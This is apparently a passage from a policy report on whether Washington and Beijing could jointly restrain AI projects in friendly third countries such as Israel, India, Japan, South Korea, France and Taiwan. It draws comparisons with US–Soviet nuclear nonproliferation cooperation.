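If Washington asked Beijing to limit what China supplies to Russia and Iran, Beijing could ask Washington to restrain its friends in return. Some of those friends may be closer to the frontier than any state Washington calls hostile. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from organisations in the US in 2024, 15 from China, three from France and one each from Israel and South Korea, but none from Russia or Iran. The count is two years old and depends on what its compilers consider notable, and Russia's Sber has since released models about as large as France's. But America's friends can legally buy Nvidia's chips, so they have better prospects than Russia.

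### What Washington has promised its partners

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The ten governments described a "shared endeavor" to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI, including chips, know-how, ports and power supplies, from theft and hostile control. They named no hostile government, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

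All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched with six partners in December 2025 to make their supply chains less vulnerable to pressure. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute. The EU joined in June, which brings in France indirectly (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Washington has promised under Pax Silica to help protect Israeli and Japanese computing, so helping China disable it would be diplomatically awkward. The promise doesn't rule out joint enforcement against a partner, though. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out that Pax Silica is non-binding, unlike NATO's mutual-defence treaty.

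Beijing objects to the group as a whole. Asked about the declaration, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated China's opposition to closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. Neither response singles out a member's laboratory, so they are poor evidence of which projects Beijing fears.

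China has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Standard reports that it has grown from 29 members to 37 since July. In August the State Department drafted a letter to warn 35 countries that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American one, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both anyway, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing days after signing in San Francisco.

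### How Washington sorts its friends

In January 2025, the Biden administration came close to officially ranking friendly countries. Its "AI diffusion" framework let 18 allies and partners, including France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, buy advanced chips with few limits. It would have capped sales to most other countries, including Israel and India, at roughly 50,000 chips each over about two years, though they could have bought more if they met security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

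The US Energy Department also keeps a list of "sensitive" countries, whose citizens need extra vetting before they can work at American national laboratories. India, Israel and Taiwan have been on it for years, and the department added South Korea in 2025. China, Russia and Iran are on it too, but the department says a listing doesn't make a country an adversary. It lists countries for reasons that include nuclear proliferation and regional instability, so the list reflects general caution about sharing technology more than fear of foreign AI.

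Together, the two documents suggest that officials trust India and Israel less with technology than they trust France or Japan. Both are about leakage and security, and neither covers how likely a country's engineers are to lose control of a model.

### Israel

Israel's government has ambitious AI plans but little hardware. Its first national supercomputer gives companies and universities access to 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips at reduced prices, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. In August the government adopted a strategy for at least 100,000 AI chips, starting with 5,000. In the strategy, it assumes that Israel's advantage won't come from building the largest models, according to the National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026).

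By November the directorate's head, Erez Askal, was also calling for a sovereign foundation model, a general-purpose model that Israel would own (JNS's *Israel’s national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026)). Askal wants 300,000 chips, including 100,000 for domestic needs such as defence (Wrobel, *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*). His plan would cost $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and the government hasn't committed any of the money. The directorate's national plan has no itemised budget, whereas an earlier proposal was to spend 25 billion shekels over five years (Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*).

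Israel's private companies are stronger. Nvidia's chief technology officer, Michael Kagan, ranks Israel third in the world in technical skill, after the United States and China, though his own company employs many Israeli chip designers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, has released its Jamba language models since 2024, but they have not matched the leading American or Chinese ones.

The hardest case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024. It calls itself an American company, and its staff of just over 50 work in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It has raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in it and agreed to supply chips that will increase its computing power about tenfold,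 according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

SSI's website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Scher and colleagues would forbid even a well-intentioned company from building that product until someone knows how to do so safely. If governments judged how dangerous laboratories are by what they are trying to build, SSI would rank near the top. Beijing would probably regard it as an American laboratory and expect Washington to stop it. If Washington did, and the researchers moved to SSI's Tel Aviv office to continue, Israel would have to decide whether to let them. They would still need far more chips than Israel's national supercomputer has.

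The Israeli army's AI has done the most visible harm. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts. In 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Microsoft cut off a defence ministry unit from some of its services after reports that the unit had stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers. None of this required a frontier model. These systems endanger Palestinians and Israel's enemies in the region, but they do not directly threaten the US or China.

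Washington treats Israel as a partner in AI. In January 2026 the two governments announced a partnership on AI and chips, and Israel was the first country to sign such a joint statement under Pax Silica, according to The Ritz Herald's *United States and Israel Launch Strategic Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are competing for Israeli government and defence budgets (Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026)).

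Washington has restrained Israeli technology before. In 2000 it pressed Israel to cancel the sale of Phalcon early-warning aircraft to China. In 2005 it objected to Israeli work on drones that China had already bought, and Israel tightened its export rules. In 2021 the Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli maker of phone spyware. Each time, Washington acted against a sale or a company rather than Israel's ability to build the technology. It would probably treat an Israeli AI company that sold to China the same way.

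American restrictions can also make allies want their own AI systems. Askal argues that Israel should develop its own AI because it can't count on the United States for continuous access to models. He argued this five months after the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. Denying technology to allies could therefore lead to more of the projects that joint enforcement would have to stop.

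There is little evidence of how Beijing sees Israeli AI. Chinese officials have criticised Israel for its conduct in Gaza and its attacks on Iran, but none is known to have called an Israeli laboratory a threat. China also does business in Israel, where a Chinese state company operates a container terminal in Haifa. By Kroenig's argument, China loses little if Israel grows stronger, because it can't project force that far. It does lose if Israeli strikes on Iran disrupt the oil trade. Beijing might still propose Israel for a joint list as a bargaining move, to match an American demand about Iran and to please Arab governments. Such a proposal would be only weak evidence that Beijing fears Israeli AI.

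### India

India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time. Much of the money subsidises computing power, and the mission has gathered about 38,000 chips for Indian companies and researchers to rent. It also lent chips to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that presented a 105-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, in February 2026. Sarvam designed the model for Indian languages, and it is much smaller than China's leading open-weight models. American companies are building larger projects in India than the mission is. Google, for example, is spending about $15 billion on an AI data centre complex in Visakhapatnam.

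The US has courted India unevenly. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil, and he lowered them the following February. Asia Times noted that India was absent when Pax Silica started. India joined in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, which argues that the pact should be judged by whether it makes chips and minerals easier to get. By June, some Indian organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos model.

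Washington's main worry about India is probably that chips will leak to Russia, more than to China. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers with advanced Nvidia or AMD chips to Russia that year. Indian law allowed the trade, because India doesn't enforce American sanctions. Even so, the United States let India into its favoured group of chip buyers in 2026. Washington sees India as a counterweight to China, and would give that up by helping Beijing close an Indian laboratory.

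China treats India both as a rival and as a customer. India's deputy army chief said in July 2025 that China gave Pakistan live information about Indian forces during the fighting that May. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had sent hundreds of Chinese engineers home from its Indian factories after Beijing informally discouraged companies from moving technology and skilled staff to India. If Beijing wants to slow phone manufacturing in India, it presumably doesn't want India to have strong military AI on the Himalayan border either.

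Yet at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the group. The two policies fit together if China is willing to share models but not the skills for manufacturing hardware. Open models can get Indian companies used to Chinese software without helping India build a chip industry. India has been cautious about the offer. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would run DeepSeek's models on domestic servers to keep users' data in the country.

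There is strong evidence that Beijing sees India as a military rival, but only weak evidence that it fears Indian AI in particular. The models Indian developers have produced are weak, and the available evidence suggests Beijing would worry more about American chips in India than about an Indian developer such as Sarvam.

### France and South Korea

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, in 2023. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Its largest shareholder is ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The French armed forces ministry agreed in early 2026 to use Mistral's models.

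In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea's government and companies more than 260,000 chips, over seven times the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 the following month. The government also runs a competition to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated a team from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because the team had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. One of the remaining teams, SK Telecom's, had built a model with 519 billion parameters. Korean companies also make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so a determined Korean government would depend less on foreign suppliers than most governments would.

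If Washington and Beijing worried only about losing control of AI, they would worry more about these projects than about any in Iran. The EU and South Korea do regulate AI for safety. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, and Mistral has signed the voluntary code for complying with it. A South Korean law with rules for the most powerful systems took effect in January 2026. These laws don't prove that engineers could control a much stronger system, but they would give inspectors a starting point.

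Washington's complaints about Mistral concern trade. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named it among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU kept applying its digital rules to American firms. The officials who listed it see it as a business to bargain over. The main American concern about South Korea is that technology will leak out, and perhaps that the country will acquire nuclear weapons, which many South Koreans want.

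Beijing has been friendlier to French AI than Washington has. Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024. When France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. France is also too far away to threaten China much.

South Korea is close to China and hosts about 28,500 American troops. From 2016, China punished Korean businesses because Seoul had agreed to host an American missile defence system, whose radar Beijing said could see into China. Relations have since improved, and Samsung and SK Hynix still make memory chips in China. The missile dispute is the best clue to how China might react to Korean AI, because China was objecting to an installation in Korea that strengthened American forces. Beijing would therefore probably worry more about South Korea than France, but only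 if the American army were using Korean systems.

### Japan

Beijing might rank Japan high, but not because of its AI models. Sakana AI in Tokyo is known for its research, and SoftBank, NTT and NEC have all built Japanese-language models. Other Japanese developers start from Chinese models. ELYZA, a Tokyo company in the KDDI telecoms group, released a reasoning model based on Qwen in 2025. None of these models had reached the frontier by late 2025, when Japanese media reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years to help a new company build a much larger domestic model.

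The case for ranking Japan high comes from China's export bans, which have expanded since January 2026. That month, China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military, with a catch-all that lets the Ministry of Commerce block sales to civilian companies if those sales could help the military. The ban also covers companies in other countries that pass Chinese goods on to Japan, according to Mondaq's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls On Dual-Use Items To Japan*. In February, the ministry banned dual-use exports to named Japanese companies, including IHI and NEC, according to Outlook India's *China Sanctions 40 Japanese Firms, Tightens Curbs on Dual-use Exports*.

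On 29 June China added 20 more Japanese organisations to the banned list, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, a defence ministry research body (Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026)). It put another 20 on a watch list because it couldn't verify who would use the goods. Anyone exporting to a company on the watch list, such as the drone maker Terra Drone, must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods won't help Japan's military, according to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026).

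The ministry's reasons go beyond any single dispute. Its spokesperson accused Japan of "neo-militarism", and China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) says the controls aim to curb Japan's remilitarisation and nuclear ambitions. Walt's theory would predict such worries about a rich neighbour whose intentions Beijing distrusts. Kroenig's would too, because Japan could obstruct China if it used force over Taiwan, and better Japanese AI for finding ships or defending networks would make that easier.

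A simpler explanation is that Beijing is punishing Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi for her November 2025 remark about a war over Taiwan. The ministry still urges Japan to "correct its wrongdoings", which implies that Beijing might lift the bans if Tokyo gave way. But the ministry widened the bans twice in the six months after the first order. If Beijing wanted only an apology, it might have left them unchanged and waited.

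Neither explanation is specifically about AI. NEC has a language model, but its defence business is the likelier reason for the ban. The ministry says its measures cover only dual-use goods and a minority of Japanese organisations, and it hasn't stopped Japanese developers from downloading Qwen. The bans are therefore good evidence that Beijing fears Japanese military power, but they only indirectly suggest that it would fear Japanese military AI.

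China's exports give Beijing little power over Japanese AI laboratories, which mostly need Nvidia chips. Its rare earths and special metals matter more to Japanese makers of chip equipment and weapons. To stop a Japanese AI project without force, Beijing would need Washington to withhold the chips. But Washington has reasons to refuse. About 55,000 American troops are in Japan, SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Washington has as little reason to worry about leakage from Japan as from any other country considered here.

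### Taiwan

Taiwanese models are modest. In 2025 Foxconn announced FoxBrain, which it had adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 in about four weeks on 120 Nvidia H100 chips. Taiwan matters more to joint enforcement as a supplier than as a target, because TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If Washington and Beijing wanted to deny chips to a project in a third country, they would need TSMC's cooperation.

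Taiwan can hardly be a joint target, because the two governments disagree about its status. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so it doesn't regard a laboratory there as belonging to a third party. It would not sign a joint list that named Taiwan beside Japan and France, because that would treat Taiwan as separate from China. A list that described a Taiwanese laboratory as Chinese would imply that Beijing has authority over it. Washington recognises the People's Republic as China's government but has only "acknowledged" its claim to Taiwan, without endorsing it.

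Diplomats have worked around this problem before. Taiwan takes part in APEC as "Chinese Taipei". The International Atomic Energy Agency's board recognised Beijing as China's only government in 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. A list could name a company or a building and leave out the government. Beijing did this on its own in July 2025, when it put eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in aerospace and defence, on its export control list.

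The larger difficulty is enforcement. Taipei wouldn't admit Chinese inspectors, because their presence would support Beijing's claim to govern the island. If all the inspectors were American, Beijing would be accepting foreign enforcement on territory it considers its own. Beijing could also use force and call it policing, and Washington would suspect that the real aim was TSMC.

Even small diplomatic gestures over Taiwan draw objections from China. When G7 foreign ministers criticised Chinese activity near Taiwan in November 2026, Mao Ning called their statement "absurd" and accused the group of bloc politics, according to ABC Color's *China acusa al G7 de injerencia tras rechazar "cambios unilaterales"* (2026). Even the United States handles Taiwan's status carefully. It invited Taiwan to the first Pax Silica summit only as a special guest, and Taiwan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

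The two governments would probably leave Taiwan off any list and bargain separately over whom TSMC may supply. Washington already influences this through export controls on chips made with American technology. The controls target China, among others, so Beijing would want its own access restored first.

### How the rankings compare

The table ranks the five countries from most worrying (1) to least worrying (5). Every position is an inference, based mainly on the 2025 chip framework and the Energy Department's list for Washington, and on distance, military disputes and trade restrictions for Beijing. The middle positions could easily change. The table omits SSI because it is an American company.

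The US and Chinese rankings of the five countries are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.1. Japan causes most of the difference. Without it the correlation rises to 0.8, although with four countries, swapping two of them can change the figure a good deal. India is near the top of both rankings, but Washington worries that it will pass technology to Russia, while Beijing worries that it will use the technology against China. Washington considers all five countries friends, so ranking India first means only that it would watch India's chips more closely than Japan's.

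| Country | Known capability | Washington's rank (inferred) | Beijing's rank (inferred) | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Modest models; about 38,000 subsidised chips | 1, for leakage to Russia | 2, as a border rival | Moderate on rivalry, weak on AI |
| Israel | Skilled companies; few public chips | 2, for leakage and spyware | 4, for its effect on Iran and oil | Moderate for Washington, weak for Beijing |
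| South Korea | Large models; over 260,000 chips promised | 3, for leakage | 3, for its American bases | Weak for both |
| France | Europe's best-known developer | 4, mostly over trade | 5, distant and cooperative | Weak for Washington, moderate for Beijing |
| Japan | Many smaller models; a larger one planned | 5, a close ally | 1, for its military and Taiwan | Strong on Beijing's fear of its military, indirect on AI |
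| Taiwan | Modest models; most of the advanced chips | Not ranked; a supplier to protect | Not ranked; claimed as Chinese | Strong on the dispute over its status |

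## When have rival powers agreed on which states to stop?

For more than twenty years, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands while aiming thousands of them at each other. Nuclear proliferation is the best-documented test of whether rivals can agree on which states to stop, because historians now have archives from several of the governments involved.

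A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It can enrich natural uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for signature. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help with civilian nuclear energy and to work towards disarmament.

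### Why two enemies cooperated

Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that most countries were glad to accept, and others see it as a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept the weapons to themselves. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think it had to be both. Their paper *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) presents a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how governments choose when each one's best move depends on what the others do.

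On one account, most governments would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than join an arms race, provided that their neighbours hold back too. A few want nuclear weapons regardless, and unless someone coerces them into stopping, their neighbours lose the reason to hold back. Coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could manage it only because there were few holdouts. Each superpower also needed the other to cooperate, since the other could otherwise exploit its efforts, for instance by taking in a client it had punished.

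The United States and the Soviet Union reached their understanding on nuclear nonproliferation in private and sometimes disguised it, so Coe and Vaynman call it collusion. They date it to the 1960s because each superpower had earlier expected to gain from letting certain clients have the bomb. That changed when nuclear-armed allies proved hard to control. France, which first tested a weapon in 1960, withdrew from NATO's military command, and China tested one in 1964 after falling out with Moscow.

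The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the work alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, is not convinced. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany, and cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was directed against that country and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. He also thinks the superpowers cooperated against proliferation partly because they had become more cautious once each could destroy the other. On this account, they agreed about West Germany, which Moscow feared, and improvised their response to other countries.

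*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that when many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another, and each seller relaxes its conditions to win the contract. India did this in the 1950s with Britain, France, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union. The plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test was produced in a Canadian reactor and extracted at a plant based on American reprocessing technology.

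In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. France and West Germany joined only under pressure from both superpowers. Gheorghe argues that great powers can run such a cartel when one of them dominates the world or when their rivalry is mild, but that intense rivalry gives them reasons to undermine each other's controls.

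She counts seven countries that got the bomb between 1945 and 1974 and two between 1975 and 1990. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the seven include the two superpowers that later did the policing. Without them, a new nuclear power appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight years in the second, and one more case in the second period would have made its rate the faster one. Her better evidence is the collapse in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975, and what happened to particular buyers. South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States persuaded France to withdraw and threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold, and Canada threatened to withhold its own reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

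If Coe and Vaynman's theory is right, Washington and Beijing could cooperate even during a bitter rivalry, as long as each came to see its own friends' AI projects as a nuisance. If Gheorghe's is right, they would probably have to improve their relations first. The early 1980s support Coe and Vaynman, because the superpowers kept running the suppliers' group together despite poor relations. More recently, the group's members have split in a way that fits Gheorghe's theory, with Washington and Moscow wanting to admit India and Beijing preferring Pakistan. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, also thinks that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system, though she argues that cooperation would still serve all three.

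### South Africa, Israel and Pakistan

In August 1977 the Soviet government told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence found the site. Both powers opposed a South African bomb, but for different reasons. Moscow was arming governments and movements that were fighting white rule in southern Africa, and the bomb would have threatened them. Western countries traded with South Africa and protected it, and that October the United States, Britain and France vetoed economic sanctions against it in the UN Security Council. But Washington feared that a South African bomb would weaken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and damage American standing in the rest of Africa.

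The United States and France, which was building South Africa's first nuclear power station, pressed South Africa not to test a nuclear weapon, and within three weeks President Jimmy Carter announced that it had promised not to. The joint effort prevented a test, the only part of the program that anyone had been able to see, but South Africa went on to build six weapons in secret. It dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

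The United States and the Soviet Union made no joint effort to stop Israel from getting nuclear weapons. During the 1960s the United States pressed Israel to accept inspections of its reactor at Dimona and to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to historians' reconstructions, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in September 1969 that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon and Washington would stop pressing. Macdonald suspects that Washington might have made sales of F-4 fighters depend on signing the treaty if Israel had been a less valuable friend. The Soviet Union armed Israel's Arab enemies and had broken off relations with Israel in 1967, so it had reason to object, but it had little means of forcing Israel to do anything without American help.

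*The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) treats such silence as part of American policy, since Washington tried to keep arsenals hidden when it couldn't prevent them. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), a study of when governments reveal violations, gives a principled reason for silence, arguing that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making the violators' rivals feel more threatened. But a patron can use the same argument to justify hiding a friend's project from the other enforcer, which complicates joint enforcement.

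Pakistan had two patrons, China and the United States. China had fought India in 1962 and wanted a counterweight to it. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan said China supplied a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s, though Beijing has denied helping Pakistan build the bomb. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's enrichment plant in April 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being".

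American aid to Pakistan resumed, then stopped again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. India and the Soviet Union had the most to fear from a Pakistani bomb, and Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. Washington and Beijing had agreed to stop the Soviet Union rather than Pakistan.

### India, North Korea and Iran

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998 and justified the tests by pointing to China. Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and told both countries to stop testing, stop developing nuclear weapons and join the NPT, but imposed no sanctions. Russia, India's traditional arms supplier, signed an agreement to build reactors there the same month, and China was Pakistan's friend. Russia and China both feared a nuclear war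 in South Asia, but neither wanted to give up much to punish its partner.

The United States imposed its own sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan. Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but both have kept and enlarged their arsenals.

North Korea is a harder case because China, its patron, joined in punishing it. China has a defence treaty with North Korea and accounts for most of its trade. Beijing feared that North Korea would collapse, that war would break out on the Chinese border, that Japan and South Korea would build nuclear weapons, and that American forces in the region would grow. Washington worried about its allies, and later about missiles that could reach American cities.

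The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea, in Resolution 1718, five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. Later sanctions took longer to negotiate as they cut deeper into trade. The council took eight weeks to agree on them after the test of January 2016, and nearly twelve after the test that September. In December 2017, after a long-range missile launch, it adopted Resolution 2397, which limited North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined oil products and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year, and required other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. China would not agree to stop the oil altogether. Throughout this period, the council demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons completely, but North Korea tested six between 2006 and 2017.

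Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon. In 2002 an opposition group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another near Qom. Russia was building Iran's nuclear power station, and China bought Iranian oil. Both were less worried by an Iranian bomb than the United States was, which fits Kroenig's theory, but they wanted to avoid an American or Israeli attack on Iran. Between 2006 and 2010 they voted for four rounds of UN sanctions after weakening them. In 2010 American officials encouraged Saudi Arabia to reassure Beijing about its oil supply, and Russia cancelled a sale of air-defence missiles to Iran.

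For years, six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and it refused. In the agreement of July 2015, they let Iran enrich uranium, but for fifteen years it could enrich only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. By American estimates, the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to a year.

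The agreement also kept Russia and China from using a veto to shield Iran. If one of the parties complained that Iran was cheating, the Security Council would vote on whether to *continue* lifting the sanctions, so a veto would bring them back. The sanctions regimes against both North Korea and Iran broke down after 2017, but this procedure shows that Russia and China were willing to give up in advance their power to shield one friendly state under one set of rules.

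### What the agreements had in common

Four conditions recur in these cases. No patron was willing to give up much to protect the target state, the danger threatened both powers, something visible had happened, and the demand was modest. The table's entries are judgments, and a historian could dispute several.

| Case | Would a patron pay to protect it? | Did both powers feel in danger? | Visible event | Demand | Result |
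|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Not to defend a test | Partly | Test site | Don't test | Test cancelled; weapons built in secret |
| Israel, after 1969 | Yes, the US | No | None | Stay silent (US only) | No joint action |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Yes, China and the US | No | None | Don't test (US only) | No joint action |
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | A little | Yes, of a regional war | Tests | Stop testing; disarm | Testing stopped; arsenals grew |
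| North Korea, 2006–2017 | China, but less each time | Yes | Tests and missiles | Disarm completely | Heavy sanctions; tests continued |
| Iran, 2006–2015 | Russia and China, a little | Mainly of a war over it | Secret plants exposed | Suspend, then limit, enrichment | Sanctions, then an agreement |

Three of the conditions seem to affect whether the powers agree, and modest demands affect whether the target obeys. North Korea met the first three by 2017, and the sanctions on it were severe, but it had little reason to stop testing when it would have to give up its whole arsenal to get relief. The 1998 resolution made both modest and large demands of India and Pakistan, which stopped testing and ignored the rest. They might have stopped anyway, since both had got what they wanted from the tests.

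Reid Pauly has suggested a further reason why modest demands work, according to the Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021). Nuclear technology has civilian uses, so a government that gives way can deny that it ever wanted a bomb and avoid humiliation at home. Iran could accept limits on enrichment while insisting that its programme had always been peaceful, but North Korea could not make that claim once it had tested a nuclear weapon.

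The conditions were drawn from the same six cases they explain, so other cases are a fairer test. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, was highly visible, but the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had by then accepted the treaty, and a nuclear India was useful against China. An explosion is evidently not enough when one of the powers favours the country responsible. It is not necessary either, since South Korea tested nothing and the United States stopped its programme by pressing its suppliers. Scheinman (2021) credits American pressure with an outsized part in ending the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. A patron that wants to stop a client's project does not need an incident to persuade a rival, though it may need the rival not to interfere.

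The shared danger can also be indirect. In the Iranian case, Moscow and Beijing agreed partly because they feared what Washington would do if they refused. Threats of sabotage like those Hendrycks and colleagues expect could push China towards an agreement about a third party's AI in the same way, but they could also push China towards arming the third party.

### Trading one friend for another

None of the six cases was a direct trade in which two powers each stopped a friendly country's project. The NPT came closest. Washington dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany, while Moscow accepted that American weapons would stay on West German soil under American control. Each then worked to bring its own side into the treaty, through what Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes as a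 mix of bribes and threats applied country by country.

More often, one power offered the other something unrelated in return for its help. In April 2017, Trump said he had told Xi that China would get a far better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem.

A straight swap, in which each government halts its friend's project, is hard to keep. Take the invented projects V, which belongs to an American ally, and W, which belongs to a country close to China. Suppose that neither government fears loss of control, and that a patron loses 1 unit of goodwill by halting a friend's project. If both projects halt, Washington removes 0.4 units of danger from V and 1.6 from W, for a net gain of 1. Beijing removes 2.8 from V and 0.2 from W, for a net gain of 2. But if Washington secretly lets V continue while Beijing stops W, Washington gains 1.6. Beijing could likewise gain 2.8 by secretly letting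 W continue while Washington stops V. Both governments would do better by cheating, so the swap would need inspectors both trusted.

Now suppose that both take loss of control seriously, so that A is 20. Washington sees 8.4 units of danger in V, and Beijing sees 4.2 in W, each far more than the 1 unit of goodwill at stake. Each would want to stop its own friend's project whatever the other did, so neither would have any reason to cheat on a swap, but they would hardly need one.

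A more modest bargain, in which each power promises not to supply an AI project that the other has cut off, may be more useful. Pressing an ally is riskier when it can turn to another supplier. In 1967 Moscow offered Romania a reactor on condition that it use Soviet fuel and send the spent fuel back. Romania bought Canadian reactors instead, and later got French equipment for extracting plutonium. Coe and Vaynman found that once the superpowers were colluding, they did not try to help or protect countries that wanted the bomb. Under a similar bargain on AI, if Washington let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, Huawei would not replace the chips. Beijing would want something comparable in return, and it is not obvious which of its clients Washington could offer not to supply.

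### How far AI resembles the bomb

Seismometers around the world can record a nuclear explosion, but a dangerous AI model can finish training without anyone outside the building noticing. Washington and Beijing might have to wait for an accident or an attack, and then agree on whose system had caused it. In 1977 the Soviet Union acted before South Africa had carried out any nuclear test, but a deep shaft in the Kalahari surrounded by instruments has few innocent uses, while a data centre has thousands.

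That ambiguity would help a government that wanted to back down. Pauly's argument applies at least as well to AI as to enrichment, because a state could switch its chips to ordinary commercial work and say it had never planned anything else. It could also start again more easily than a country that had filled a reactor with concrete.

Denying supplies would delay an AI project less than a nuclear weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and a country without a reprocessing plant is no closer to that amount after ten years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year. Delays like the eight or twelve weeks that the Security Council spent on each North Korean resolution in 2016 would also matter more for AI.

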